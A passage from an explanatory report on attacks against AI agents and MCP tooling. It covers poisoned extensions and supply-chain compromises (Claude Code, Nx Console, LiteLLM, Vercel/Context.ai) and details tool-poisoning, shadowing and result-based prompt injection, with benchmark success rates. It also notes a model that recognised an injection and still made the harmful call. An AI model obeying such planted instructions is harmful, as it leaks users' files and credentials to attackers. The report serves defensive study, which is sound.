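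The attacker had inserted code at the start of the extension's main file and left the rest mostly unchanged. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the code sent the attacker the computer's name, operating system and public internet address, the username, the home and working folders, and the email address used with Git, the version-control software behind GitHub. It also sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often keep credentials in them.

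The code didn't send the values of those variables. Calum Hall, chief executive of Phorion, the security company that spotted the extension, noted that the attacker could use the names alone to decide which machines to search first. The attacker probably meant to fetch the credentials by hand after logging in.

To make that possible, the code set up remote access through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer from elsewhere. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys the user's account accepts, then tried to switch on the computer's SSH service. It also opened a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server so that the attacker could log in over that connection. If the connection failed, the code retried about once a minute.

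On most machines, the extension failed to switch on the SSH service because it usually lacked the administrator rights this requires. The attacker had also made programming mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains that on a Mac, the code first checked whether remote login was off. Without administrator rights, the check returned an error, so the code skipped the step. On Windows, the code passed its commands to a Unix program that a standard Windows installation doesn't have.

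Hall warned against relying on these mistakes. The attacker's key would work on a Mac where remote login was already on or where the user later turned it on. Uninstalling the extension left the key and the start-up scripts in place. Cursor and the attacker's hosting provider took the server offline, which stopped both the connections and the reports. Cursor has not said how many machines the attacker had working access to.

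Reports differ on where the malicious version appeared. Phorion said it found the extension on Open VSX, which supplies extensions to several editors that cannot use Microsoft's marketplace. Another research group, OpenSourceMalware, also said it had confirmed the malicious code there, according to COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu*. Cursor said the malicious version appeared in Cursor's own marketplace, as did Arghire (2026) in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that the Open VSX version was compromised.

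Open VSX had become the default library for Cursor's marketplace in mid-2025, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, so a researcher may have confused the two. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt its marketplace, which also suggests a problem in its own systems. If the extension had been on Open VSX as well, users of other editors would have been at risk, and Cursor's upper limit of 5,000 users would not include them. Mynavi News reports that Microsoft analysed the code and found no sign of the malicious package in Microsoft's own marketplace or on npm.

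How the attacker got in is also unknown. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor has not explained the intrusion, and that Anthropic said neither its systems nor its employees' laptops had been compromised. An attacker who has a developer's publishing token can hijack an extension without breaking into a marketplace. A year earlier, the security company Wiz had found that the developers of several extensions had accidentally made their tokens public.

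Attackers hijacked another extension, Nx Console, with far worse results. The extension, a tool for managing software projects, had more than 2.2 million installations when they published a malicious version on Microsoft's marketplace on 18 May 2026. StepSecurity found that this version stole tokens and secrets directly, including those for GitHub, npm and Amazon's cloud. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that GitHub's head of security named it as the cause of a break-in at GitHub itself. Only some of the installations can have received the malicious version, but a single developer's machine could be enough to give the attackers a route into a large company.

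Checking a publisher's name helps against impersonation, but Sharma said of the Claude Code case that it "doesn't help when the publisher is real". Nx Console's publisher, for example, had a verified badge. In an impersonation case in January 2026, an attacker published a fake extension for the AI assistant Moltbot on Microsoft's extension marketplace and used it to install remote-access software. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) notes that Moltbot had no real extension, so a user who checked the project's own pages would have found none.

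### Registries and hosting services

Many users find MCP servers through online directories, often called registries or marketplaces. As part of a study of how MCP software executes commands, OX Security submitted a harmless test entry to eleven of these directories, and nine accepted it, according to Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). Some of the nine had hundreds of thousands of visitors a month.

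A directory's acceptance of the entry does not show that anyone installed it. The entry also contained no real malware, so a directory that scans only for known malware would have had little reason to reject it. The result is therefore better evidence of whether anyone reviews new entries than of whether the directories would catch an actual attack.

Island found more than 600 listings for the FakeGit campaign's repositories on public directories, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Some of these sites had copied the attackers' instructions, including the malicious download link, onto their own pages. A user who found the same fake project on GitHub and in a directory could take the second listing as confirmation that the project was legitimate.

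In October 2026, OX Security reported on 15,465 MCP servers listed in public directories and found no vetting by the marketplaces, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some entries pointed to expired domain names, and anyone who registers one of those names can answer the requests that agents still send to it. Others depended on consumer tunnelling services, which can make a program on a home computer reachable from the internet, so a company whose agent uses such a server may be relying on a stranger's computer.

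None of the cases described here began with a break-in at a company that hosts MCP servers. This is only limited reassurance, because customers would depend on the operator to notice and report one.

### How common is each route?

One of the few counts comes from the security company Sophos, which reviewed incidents among its own customers between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 38 incidents that involved both AI and malicious activity, 30 were software impersonation. Attackers impersonated Claude most often, in 26 cases, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (2026).

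Many of these incidents involved fake installers for AI applications, and others involved fake browser extensions. They suggest that attackers often rely on people picking the wrong download, but they do not show how often that download is an MCP server. Sophos also counted only what it detected on its customers' systems. A malicious program that takes over a browser is likely to trigger an alarm, but a mail server that adds a blind copy to emails may not. The number of reported cases for each route may therefore depend as much on how easy the attacks are to detect as on how often they happen.

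For most of these cases, a single company supplied the figures on scale, even where others had examined the code.

| Case | Who examined it | Where the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| postmark-mcp | Koi, Google's open-source security team, Snyk and ReversingLabs | Koi alone for the number of victims |
| FakeGit | Island; Straiker AI and Derp.ca had reported the same method earlier | Island alone |
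| Lighter and Aster servers | Apiiro; the researcher Oliver Zehentleitner had documented an earlier campaign by the same operation | Apiiro alone |
| Shai-Hulud variant on PyPI | No researcher named | No figures |
| Claude Code extension | Phorion, OpenSourceMalware, Microsoft and Cursor | Cursor alone for the limit of 5,000 users |
| Test of eleven directories | OX Security | OX Security alone |

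## How can a tool mislead an agent through text alone?

The false Postmark server, the FakeGit repositories and the tampered Claude Code extension all did harm through code that ran on the victims' machines. A server with harmless code can also do harm, because the model reads the server's tool descriptions and results alongside the user's request and may follow instructions in them. The agent then does what the attacker wants, using tools and permissions the user has already approved. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, said the problem arises because the models readily trust any text that sounds convincing.

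### Where the text can sit

The best-known method is to put malicious instructions in a tool's ordinary-language description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for this. The description can influence the model as soon as it starts planning, before anyone has called the tool, and users often don't see it in full. Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, tested the attack in Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers. The description contained instructions to read a settings file and a private login key and pass their contents in a spare parameter, and Cursor's agent followed them. The user had to confirm the call, but the confirmation window left out part of the input, including the key.

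An attacker can also put instructions in the parameter schema, which may include a short explanation of each parameter. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), notes that these explanations are free text that the model reads and the protocol does not validate. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) states that they take effect when the model fills in the parameters. Text there can therefore change what goes into a call even if it doesn't affect which tool the model picks. The text is visible in the raw tool list, but a user who checks only the main description will miss it.

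A description can also change how the agent uses another server's tool, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. In a second test, Cursor had access to a trusted email server and a malicious server that again offered only addition. The malicious tool's description included a claim that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent emails to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The attacker's own tool need never run, so the log would contain only calls to the trusted email tool, and a user would have to check the recipient to notice anything wrong.

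A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) used the same method to steal a user's chat history. A malicious server offered a "fact of the day" and showed the user a harmless description at installation. It later replaced this with a description that made the agent send the history to the attacker through the user's own WhatsApp connection. The user had to approve the outgoing message, but the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and an innocent greeting, with the stolen text far to the right. Running the malicious server in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access, would not have helped, because the server's code never touched the messages.

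Finally, the text can arrive in a tool's result, which the model reads after a call. The attacker doesn't need to control a server. Someone who can send the user a message or edit a web page that the agent will read can supply the text, while the server works as its developer intended. The user could see the text by opening the original message, but may have asked the agent to read it for them. Invariant Labs sent a prepared message to a WhatsApp user and got the agent to leak the user's contacts when it listed recent chats. The researchers had to make the message resemble the end of a data record, and found the attack slightly harder than poisoning a tool description.

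The returned data may also be an image. In a small test, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) put an attacker's address in a picture attached to an email. The agent extracted the address and used it as a message's recipient in all five runs. A comparable instruction in a tool description failed in all five.

### A weather tool that wants a file

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent has a tool for reading files and a connection to a remote weather server that a stranger runs. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example weather tool with one text parameter, for the location. The stranger's version adds a second text parameter, "context". In its description, the stranger claims that an accurate forecast requires the contents of the firm's client list.

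A user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. If the model acts on the description, it first calls the file tool to read the client list, and the host adds the contents to the model's context. The model then calls the weather tool with "Leeds" as the location argument and the client list as the context argument. The server keeps the list and returns a correct forecast, which the agent relays to the user.

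Both calls are valid under the protocol. The specification defines errors for nonexistent tools and malformed requests, but the weather tool exists and both parameters contain text, as its schema requires. The protocol has no rule about which text belongs in a parameter. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but the attacker owns this server and wrote the schema. The host has no independent description of what a weather tool needs, so it can't tell from the schema that a client list is out of place.

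The MCP specification says clients SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that the user can stop data from leaking. This step is optional, and it works only if the window shows the whole input and the user reads it.

The agent, which was allowed to read the file, sent it to the weather server. The server never ran any code on the firm's machine.

### The first benchmark on real servers

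Invariant Labs had shown that such attacks were possible, but not how often they worked. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first benchmark for tool poisoning on real MCP servers. They wrote poisoned tools to accompany 353 genuine tools from 45 servers. The benchmark has 1,348 test cases by the paper's count, although its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. Each case pairs a harmless request, such as creating a file, with a poisoned description.

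The researchers tested 20 model settings, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without its reasoning mode. On average, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Attacks that altered a parameter in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, were the most successful type, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these attacks are harder for a model to detect because the call itself matches the request.

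The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model produced a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the harmful instruction, even if no damage occurred. In one sample case, the instruction was to read a private key, so a request to read it would count even though nothing had left the machine. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because it is less stealthy, and these calls made up 18.9% of the failures. The tools were realistic, but each task was a single short request, and the researchers did not test any defences.

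Few models recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%, and most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the malicious instruction. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. For example, turning on reasoning in the smallest Qwen3 model raised the attack's success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. The pattern was not consistent, though, since the next larger Qwen3 model had a lower rate than the smallest both with and without reasoning.

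For the MCPTox benchmark, Wang and colleagues also took attacks that other researchers had written for tool results and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none succeeded. They suspect that attacks work better in results, which stand out more because they are the latest text in the context. After its WhatsApp tests, Invariant Labs guessed that descriptions work better, partly because developers may train models to give results less authority. The benchmark doesn't settle the question, because the attacks' wording may have mattered more than their location. The moved attacks contained only a harmful command, while those written for MCPTox also specified when to carry it out and gave a plausible reason.

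### Measuring what the agent actually did

Hao and Tan used a stricter test of success in April 2026. They ran agents through three workflows (handling email, processing documents and monitoring cryptocurrency prices) and checked the record of tool calls instead of relying on the agent's account. They counted an attack as successful only if protected data reached the attacker or the agent took an unauthorised action, and if they could link the outcome to the attacker's text in the record.

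Across 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% of attacks succeeded. Tool poisoning succeeded 22.6% of the time, malicious servers that steered the agent 34.5%, and instructions in images 38.7%. Combining several attacks in one task lowered the overall success rate from 36.5% to 27.3%, possibly because the agent had to complete more steps for the attack to work.

These rates come from OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, tested on basic servers that Hao and Tan deliberately built with common security mistakes, so they do not describe current agents. Hao and Tan also tested the four models on improved servers that limited who could receive messages and checked sensitive parameters. The success rate fell from 33.3% to zero in the email workflow and from 75% to 50% in the cryptocurrency workflow, but rose from 8.3% to 25% in the document workflow. With only 36 runs per workflow, that rise may be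 due to chance.

The most recent large test is by Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace. From 22 to 24 July 2026, they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain programming interface, included for comparison. Each agent received a harmless request and had access to a malicious server and a legitimate one with working file and web tools. The researchers planted a secret in a file and used a separate server to record anything that arrived at the attacker's address.

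Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. The rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to about half.

| Model | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
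| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Success again covers several degrees of harm. The recording server received the secret in 255 runs, just under 3% of the total. In another 487, it received a request without the secret. The remaining 1,371 successes were calls the agent sent, such as a request to read the secret file or a call containing the attacker's address. Most of these went to the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built to return a dummy answer without contacting the network. The 3% is therefore a minimum for leaked secrets under these conditions, and the 22.9% success rate is closer to a measure of how often the model followed the attacker's instructions.

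The agents had no defences beyond what the models and frameworks provided. None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions, and in nine of them attacks succeeded at nearly the same overall rate, between 23% and 26%. Two others did better by accident, because Pydantic AI rejects a second tool with the same name as an existing one, which blocked 14 scenarios, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model requested. The framework still mattered for some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, whose rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar frameworks.

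*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a theoretical attack that hides instructions in characters invisible to human reviewers. When Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scenario of this kind, it failed in all 209 valid runs. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time.

### Are newer models safer?

Anthropic's newest models in the July test resisted the attack much better than its previous generation and were more likely to recognise it. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%), whereas every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, however, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

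Not every developer's models show this improvement. Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think a company's effort to train its models to resist such attacks matters more than a model's size or age, although they did not test this directly.

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it rarely manages to call a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli did not rule this out, since they did not measure whether each agent could complete its task without an attack. It might help explain why attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in the July test. However, the tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model. DeepSeek-R1's rate was identical across the nine similar frameworks, which would fit this explanation. The explanation is less likely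 for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused often.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared model generations in a related setting, where websites offer tools to agents. It measured how often a malicious tool was called by older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Of five attacks that relied on the wording of tool descriptions, three had success rates 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models. A fourth succeeded 36% of the time with both groups, and the fifth never worked. Two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded at least 94% of the time on the newer models.

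### Attackers who adapt

Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and used the same ones for every model. They acknowledge that a model may do well partly because its training included similar attacks. A real attacker can write new text, test it on the target model and publish only a version that works.

Several research teams have automated this process. *MCP-ITP* (2026) generates poisoned descriptions that work without the agent calling the poisoned tool, and Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for it. *A2M* (2026) uses records of an agent's actions to improve both a malicious tool's description and the results it returns. Its attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time on GLM-4.6, the model used to develop them, and an average of 24.5% of the time on four other models without further adjustment. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would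 therefore succeed much less often, but many companies advertise which model their product uses.

Unoptimised attacks are also an unreliable way to judge a model. *SEAL* (2026) tested attacks on tasks with several rounds, and simple tool poisoning succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the model. The optimised attacks were more consistent, but *SEAL* developed them on two small, older models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform.

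The July test also suggests that attackers would benefit from trying out their attacks first. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations of framework, model and scenario gave the same verdict both times. Whether an attack works thus seems to depend mostly on the combination and only slightly on luck. If attacks on a model succeed 12% of the time overall, an attacker can look for the scenarios that work and reuse them instead of accepting a 12% chance on every attempt.

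The measurements support the claim that text alone can make many models, including some released in 2026, misuse their tools. The bookkeeping firm also has good reason to consider security when it chooses a model, since the July rates for the best and worst models differ by a factor of more than 100. But the July test used fixed attacks, so the measurements do not show that the best models would withstand an attack designed for them.

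These rates also don't measure the firm's own risk of an attack, because every test began with a malicious server already connected or hostile text already in place. The firm's risk depends partly on how often attackers get that far, and there is little evidence on this. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two MCP directories, Smithery and Glama, but these don't establish how common the practice is. An attacker who can already run code on a victim's machine may not need to mislead a model. Text is more useful to an attacker who controls only a remote server or a message that the agent will read.

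## How does one compromised tool give access to other systems?

A compromised weather server could obtain a firm's client list, which belongs to another tool, in two ways. Its code could search the machine for the file, or its description could lead the model to fetch it. Either method may give an attacker access to much more than that file, and a diagram of the platform helps to work out how much.

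### The platform as a graph

In a graph of access, each account, secret, tool and system is a node. An arrow, called a directed edge, runs from one node to another wherever control of the first gives control of the second or data from it. At the bookkeeping firm, one edge runs from the mail server to the mail token and another from the token to the mailbox. The edges have a direction because someone who controls the mail server can open the mailbox, but being able to read the mailbox does not let anyone change the mail server's code.

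The blast radius of a compromised node is everything an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows. If *c* is the compromised node and *V* is the set of all nodes, the blast radius is

*B(c)* = { *v* in *V* : a directed path leads from *c* to *v* }

An attacker who controls a node can continue along its edges, but data taken from a node may not give access to anything else. A settings file may contain a password for another service, for example, while a list of client names gives no further access. Secrets therefore get their own nodes. The settings file has an edge to each secret it contains, and the client list has no outgoing edges.

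In a credential path, an attacker uses a stolen or shared secret to move from one system to another. The tj-actions attacker moved this way from a SpotBugs side project to Coinbase's agentkit. In an instruction path, the attacker uses text that makes the agent use another tool, so the path always goes through the model.

A stolen token works until it expires or somebody revokes it. Hostile instructions succeed only if the model follows them, which some models do far more often than others, and they can only make the agent do what its tools allow. If the firm's mail server offers only `send_email`, hostile text can make the agent send a message but not read the inbox. The token behind that tool may permit both, in which case a thief who has it could also read the inbox.

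The graph shows what an attacker could reach, which may be far more than any attacker actually reached. Unit 42's tree of almost 160,000 repositories had the same limitation.

### Five servers on one machine

In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeping firm's agent uses five local servers, for weather, files, mail, calendar and accounting. The weather server needs no credential. The file server opens the client folder on the disk. The other three each use a token for an online account, and all three tokens are in one settings file. An attacker takes over the weather server through an update.

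At first, all five servers run under one operating-system user, so the weather server can read the client folder and the settings file. The three tokens in that file give access to the mailbox, the calendar and the accounts. The attacker can then use the mailbox to reset the firm's password at its web hosting company. The agent has no connection to that company, and none of these steps involves the model.

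Now suppose the firm isolates each server in its own sandbox, gives it no token but its own, and blocks it from reading the settings file or other servers' folders. The weather server has no token and can no longer read the others', so compromising it no longer gives an attacker credentials for other systems.

Even when the weather server is isolated, the host still passes its description and results to the same model. Text in either one can make the model fetch the client files and pass them to the weather tool. The server must accept calls from the host to work, so isolation does not stop the files from reaching it. The firm could block the server's internet connection, but then the server could not get forecasts.

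| Route from the weather server | One shared user | Five isolated servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the client folder directly | Open | Closed |
| Take the mail token and open the mailbox | Open | Closed |
| Reset a password through the mailbox | Open | Closed |
| Make the model read the client folder with the file tool | Open if the model complies | Open if the model complies |
| Make the model send an email | Open if the model complies | Open if the model complies |

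The platform's five servers make 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of one server an attacker controls and another the attacker wants to use. Under the shared user, all 20 pairs have a route outside the model, because each process can read the others' files and usually alter their programs. Isolation closes all of these routes. They count as credential paths here because the shared user account serves as a shared secret.

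The model connects the same 20 pairs with only ten edges, five for text from the servers and five for calls to them. With *n* servers, 2*n* edges connect *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, so adding a sixth server creates ten new pairs, even if the user thinks of it as one small addition.

Isolation works this well only if the servers' secrets are separate. If one broad OAuth grant covers both mail and calendar, an attacker who takes over the isolated calendar server still gets the mailbox. Even strong isolation doesn't stop an attacker who takes over the mail server from resetting the firm's password at the hosting company, because that server already holds the mail token.

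### Vercel and Context.ai

A broad OAuth grant of this kind connected two companies that had no contract with each other. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an attacker had read customers' environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. Customers store API keys and database passwords in these variables. If a customer marks a variable as sensitive, Vercel prevents anyone from reading its value back.

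The attack began at Context.ai, which makes AI software for businesses. According to its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai had released a separate consumer product in June 2025, the AI Office Suite, whose agents helped build documents, presentations and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

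In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in the part of Amazon's cloud where it ran this product. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. The theft happened before the shutdown, and closing a server does not in itself cancel tokens that someone has already copied from it.

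Context.ai says the attacker appears to have used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's email and office services for organisations. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into a Vercel environment. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' non-sensitive variables.

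The two statements agree on this order, but neither explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole Workspace account, or from there into the Vercel account. The attacker could have used an emailed password reset for the last step, but nobody has confirmed this.

A feature built for agents gave Context.ai access to its users' accounts on other services, and the intruder gained the same access. The intruder could use the tokens directly, as with the bookkeeping firm's mail token, so no agent had to act. Neither company describes a model following hostile text or calling a tool.

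Vercel has not said how many customers lost data. It first identified a "limited subset" of customers and, after searching more of its logs, a small number of further accounts. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of a compromise that seemed unrelated to the April attack. GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket helped Vercel check the npm packages it publishes, and they found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

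Other claims about the breach come only from third parties. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, says the intrusion began when a password-stealing program called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai in about February 2026. An earlier version of its analysis dated the start to around June 2024, a year before the AI Office Suite existed. The February date fits Context.ai's account much better, but neither company's statement mentions the infection. According to The Hacker News (2026), someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million, but anyone can use that name, so the offer does not establish who carried out the attack.

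In the graph, the path runs from Context.ai's servers to the employee's token, then to the Workspace account, the Vercel account, the Vercel environment and the customers' variables. Each readable key among those variables may give access to another system. Refusing the "Allow All" grant would have removed the edge into Vercel and blocked the rest of the path. Marking variables as sensitive removed only the last edge, and only for customers who had done so.

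Vercel would have had trouble drawing this graph beforehand. It was not a customer of Context.ai, so the company would not have appeared on a list of Vercel's suppliers, though it would have appeared on a list of the applications to which employees had granted access. Vercel published the Context.ai application's identifier and urged other organisations to check their own accounts for it, because the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

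### Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026

A month before Vercel's disclosure, attackers had used credentials obtained through a security scanner to get into LiteLLM. LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway for all their AI applications and store the API keys for every provider there. It can also connect agents to MCP servers. In the graph of such a company, the gateway connects to many other nodes.

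On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used a stolen service account to publish a malicious version of Trivy, a program that checks software for known security problems. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also pointed 75 of the 76 tags of Trivy's GitHub action at malicious code.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its automated build. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three conditions that let the scanner reach the company's publishing credentials. The build did not pin Trivy to a version, so it took the malicious one. All steps of the build shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for PyPI and two other registries, which the scanner did not need.

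The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, and a second followed soon after. The attackers uploaded both directly with the stolen credentials and did not change LiteLLM's source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected environment variables, login keys, database passwords and cloud credentials from each machine and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

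LiteLLM describes the link to Trivy as its current understanding. OSV's public advisory, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), states the link without that caveat. BoostSecurity Labs also connects the two attacks and credits the researcher Rami McCarthy.

PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, but LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed until 16:00 UTC, when the packages were deleted. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions a Google investigation that put the affected period at more than six hours. Nobody has reconciled these figures, so an organisation checking its records should use the longest period.

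Users could receive the malware without choosing LiteLLM, through an agent framework or MCP server that depended on LiteLLM and hadn't pinned its version. The official LiteLLM container image was safe because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The totals are close, but both come from security vendors, and eSecurity Planet notes that estimates of the breach's scale vary considerably. A company's domain in the archive suggests that someone took data connected with the company, but doesn't show that an attacker then used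 the data to break in.

### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

LiteLLM published malware again on 21 October 2026, this time after an attack that began in an agent platform. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM uploaded a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents could propose changes to code on GitHub.

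Colleagues noticed the mistake quickly. They overwrote the upload and listed the exposed keys for revocation, since overwriting a file in a public repository does not delete copies that other people have already made. Nobody revoked the master key, however, and it still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform.

The platform needed a GitHub token to submit its agents' proposals. LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token from the personal account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker copied the token and gained an owner's access to every LiteLLM repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when someone uses the kind of token the attacker had.

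That same evening, the attacker uploaded new workflows to throwaway branches of LiteLLM's repositories. The workflows sent out the secrets available to the automated build, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The SpotBugs attacker had used the same method to collect secrets in March 2025.

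The attacker also got tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for API keys to AI models. Nothing else is known to have happened for the next eleven days.

On 21 October, the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release process build its package from a copy at Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The release repository's rules required an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and made the change.

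A release had also needed approval from an account tied to one physical device in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed this requirement so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the office device might not have stopped the attack, because an owner's token could have removed that requirement too. They think the attacker used separate identities to look less suspicious in the logs.

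Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and malicious container images followed seven minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The images stayed up for another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to the container registry.

This malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. Help Net Security reports that it looked for the login files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, among many other credentials. It also tried to copy the provider keys stored in LiteLLM's database. According to an analysis by the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, reported in @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026), the package also checked for new instructions every hour, so the attacker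 could later run other code on the same machines.

The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Downloads are a poor count of users here too, and this figure leaves out the container images. Stronger evidence of harm is that, about four and a half hours into the attack, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

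Many reports from the first days give a different explanation of how the tokens were stolen. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, for example, says they came from log files. LiteLLM had found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in its responses, and it suspected that an attacker had read such responses in the logs of an internal system. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that parts of its early updates were wrong and refers readers to Jensen and Wang's account. The correction concerns how this attacker got the tokens and does not withdraw the observation that tokens can end up in logs.

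The agents on the LiteLLM Agent Platform did not misbehave, and the attacker did not need them. The platform was valuable because it held a token, as at Context.ai. The agents needed permission to propose changes, but their token could also rewrite the rules for every release. That token accounts for most of the blast radius in the graph.

The March and October attacks were separate incidents. GMO Flatt Security said so on the day of the October attack, and Jensen and Wang's later account supports this. The October attack started with a key that leaked two months after the March attack. By then, LiteLLM had replaced the credentials affected in March and rebuilt its release process. Researchers attribute the March attack to TeamPCP, and no step in the October attack depended on anything TeamPCP had stolen. The Hacker News describes the October attacker as unknown. The same people could have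 returned, but no published evidence shows that they did.

### From a public repository to a private one

The attackers in all three breaches used stolen credentials to move between systems. In May 2025, Invariant Labs used GitHub's official MCP server to show how instructions in text can also provide a path. This was a test in which the researchers created the repositories and wrote the hostile text themselves, and no outsider lost any data.

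The user in the test had a public repository and some private ones, and had connected an agent to GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted an issue in which they asked for more information about the repository's author and told the reader to look at the author's other projects.

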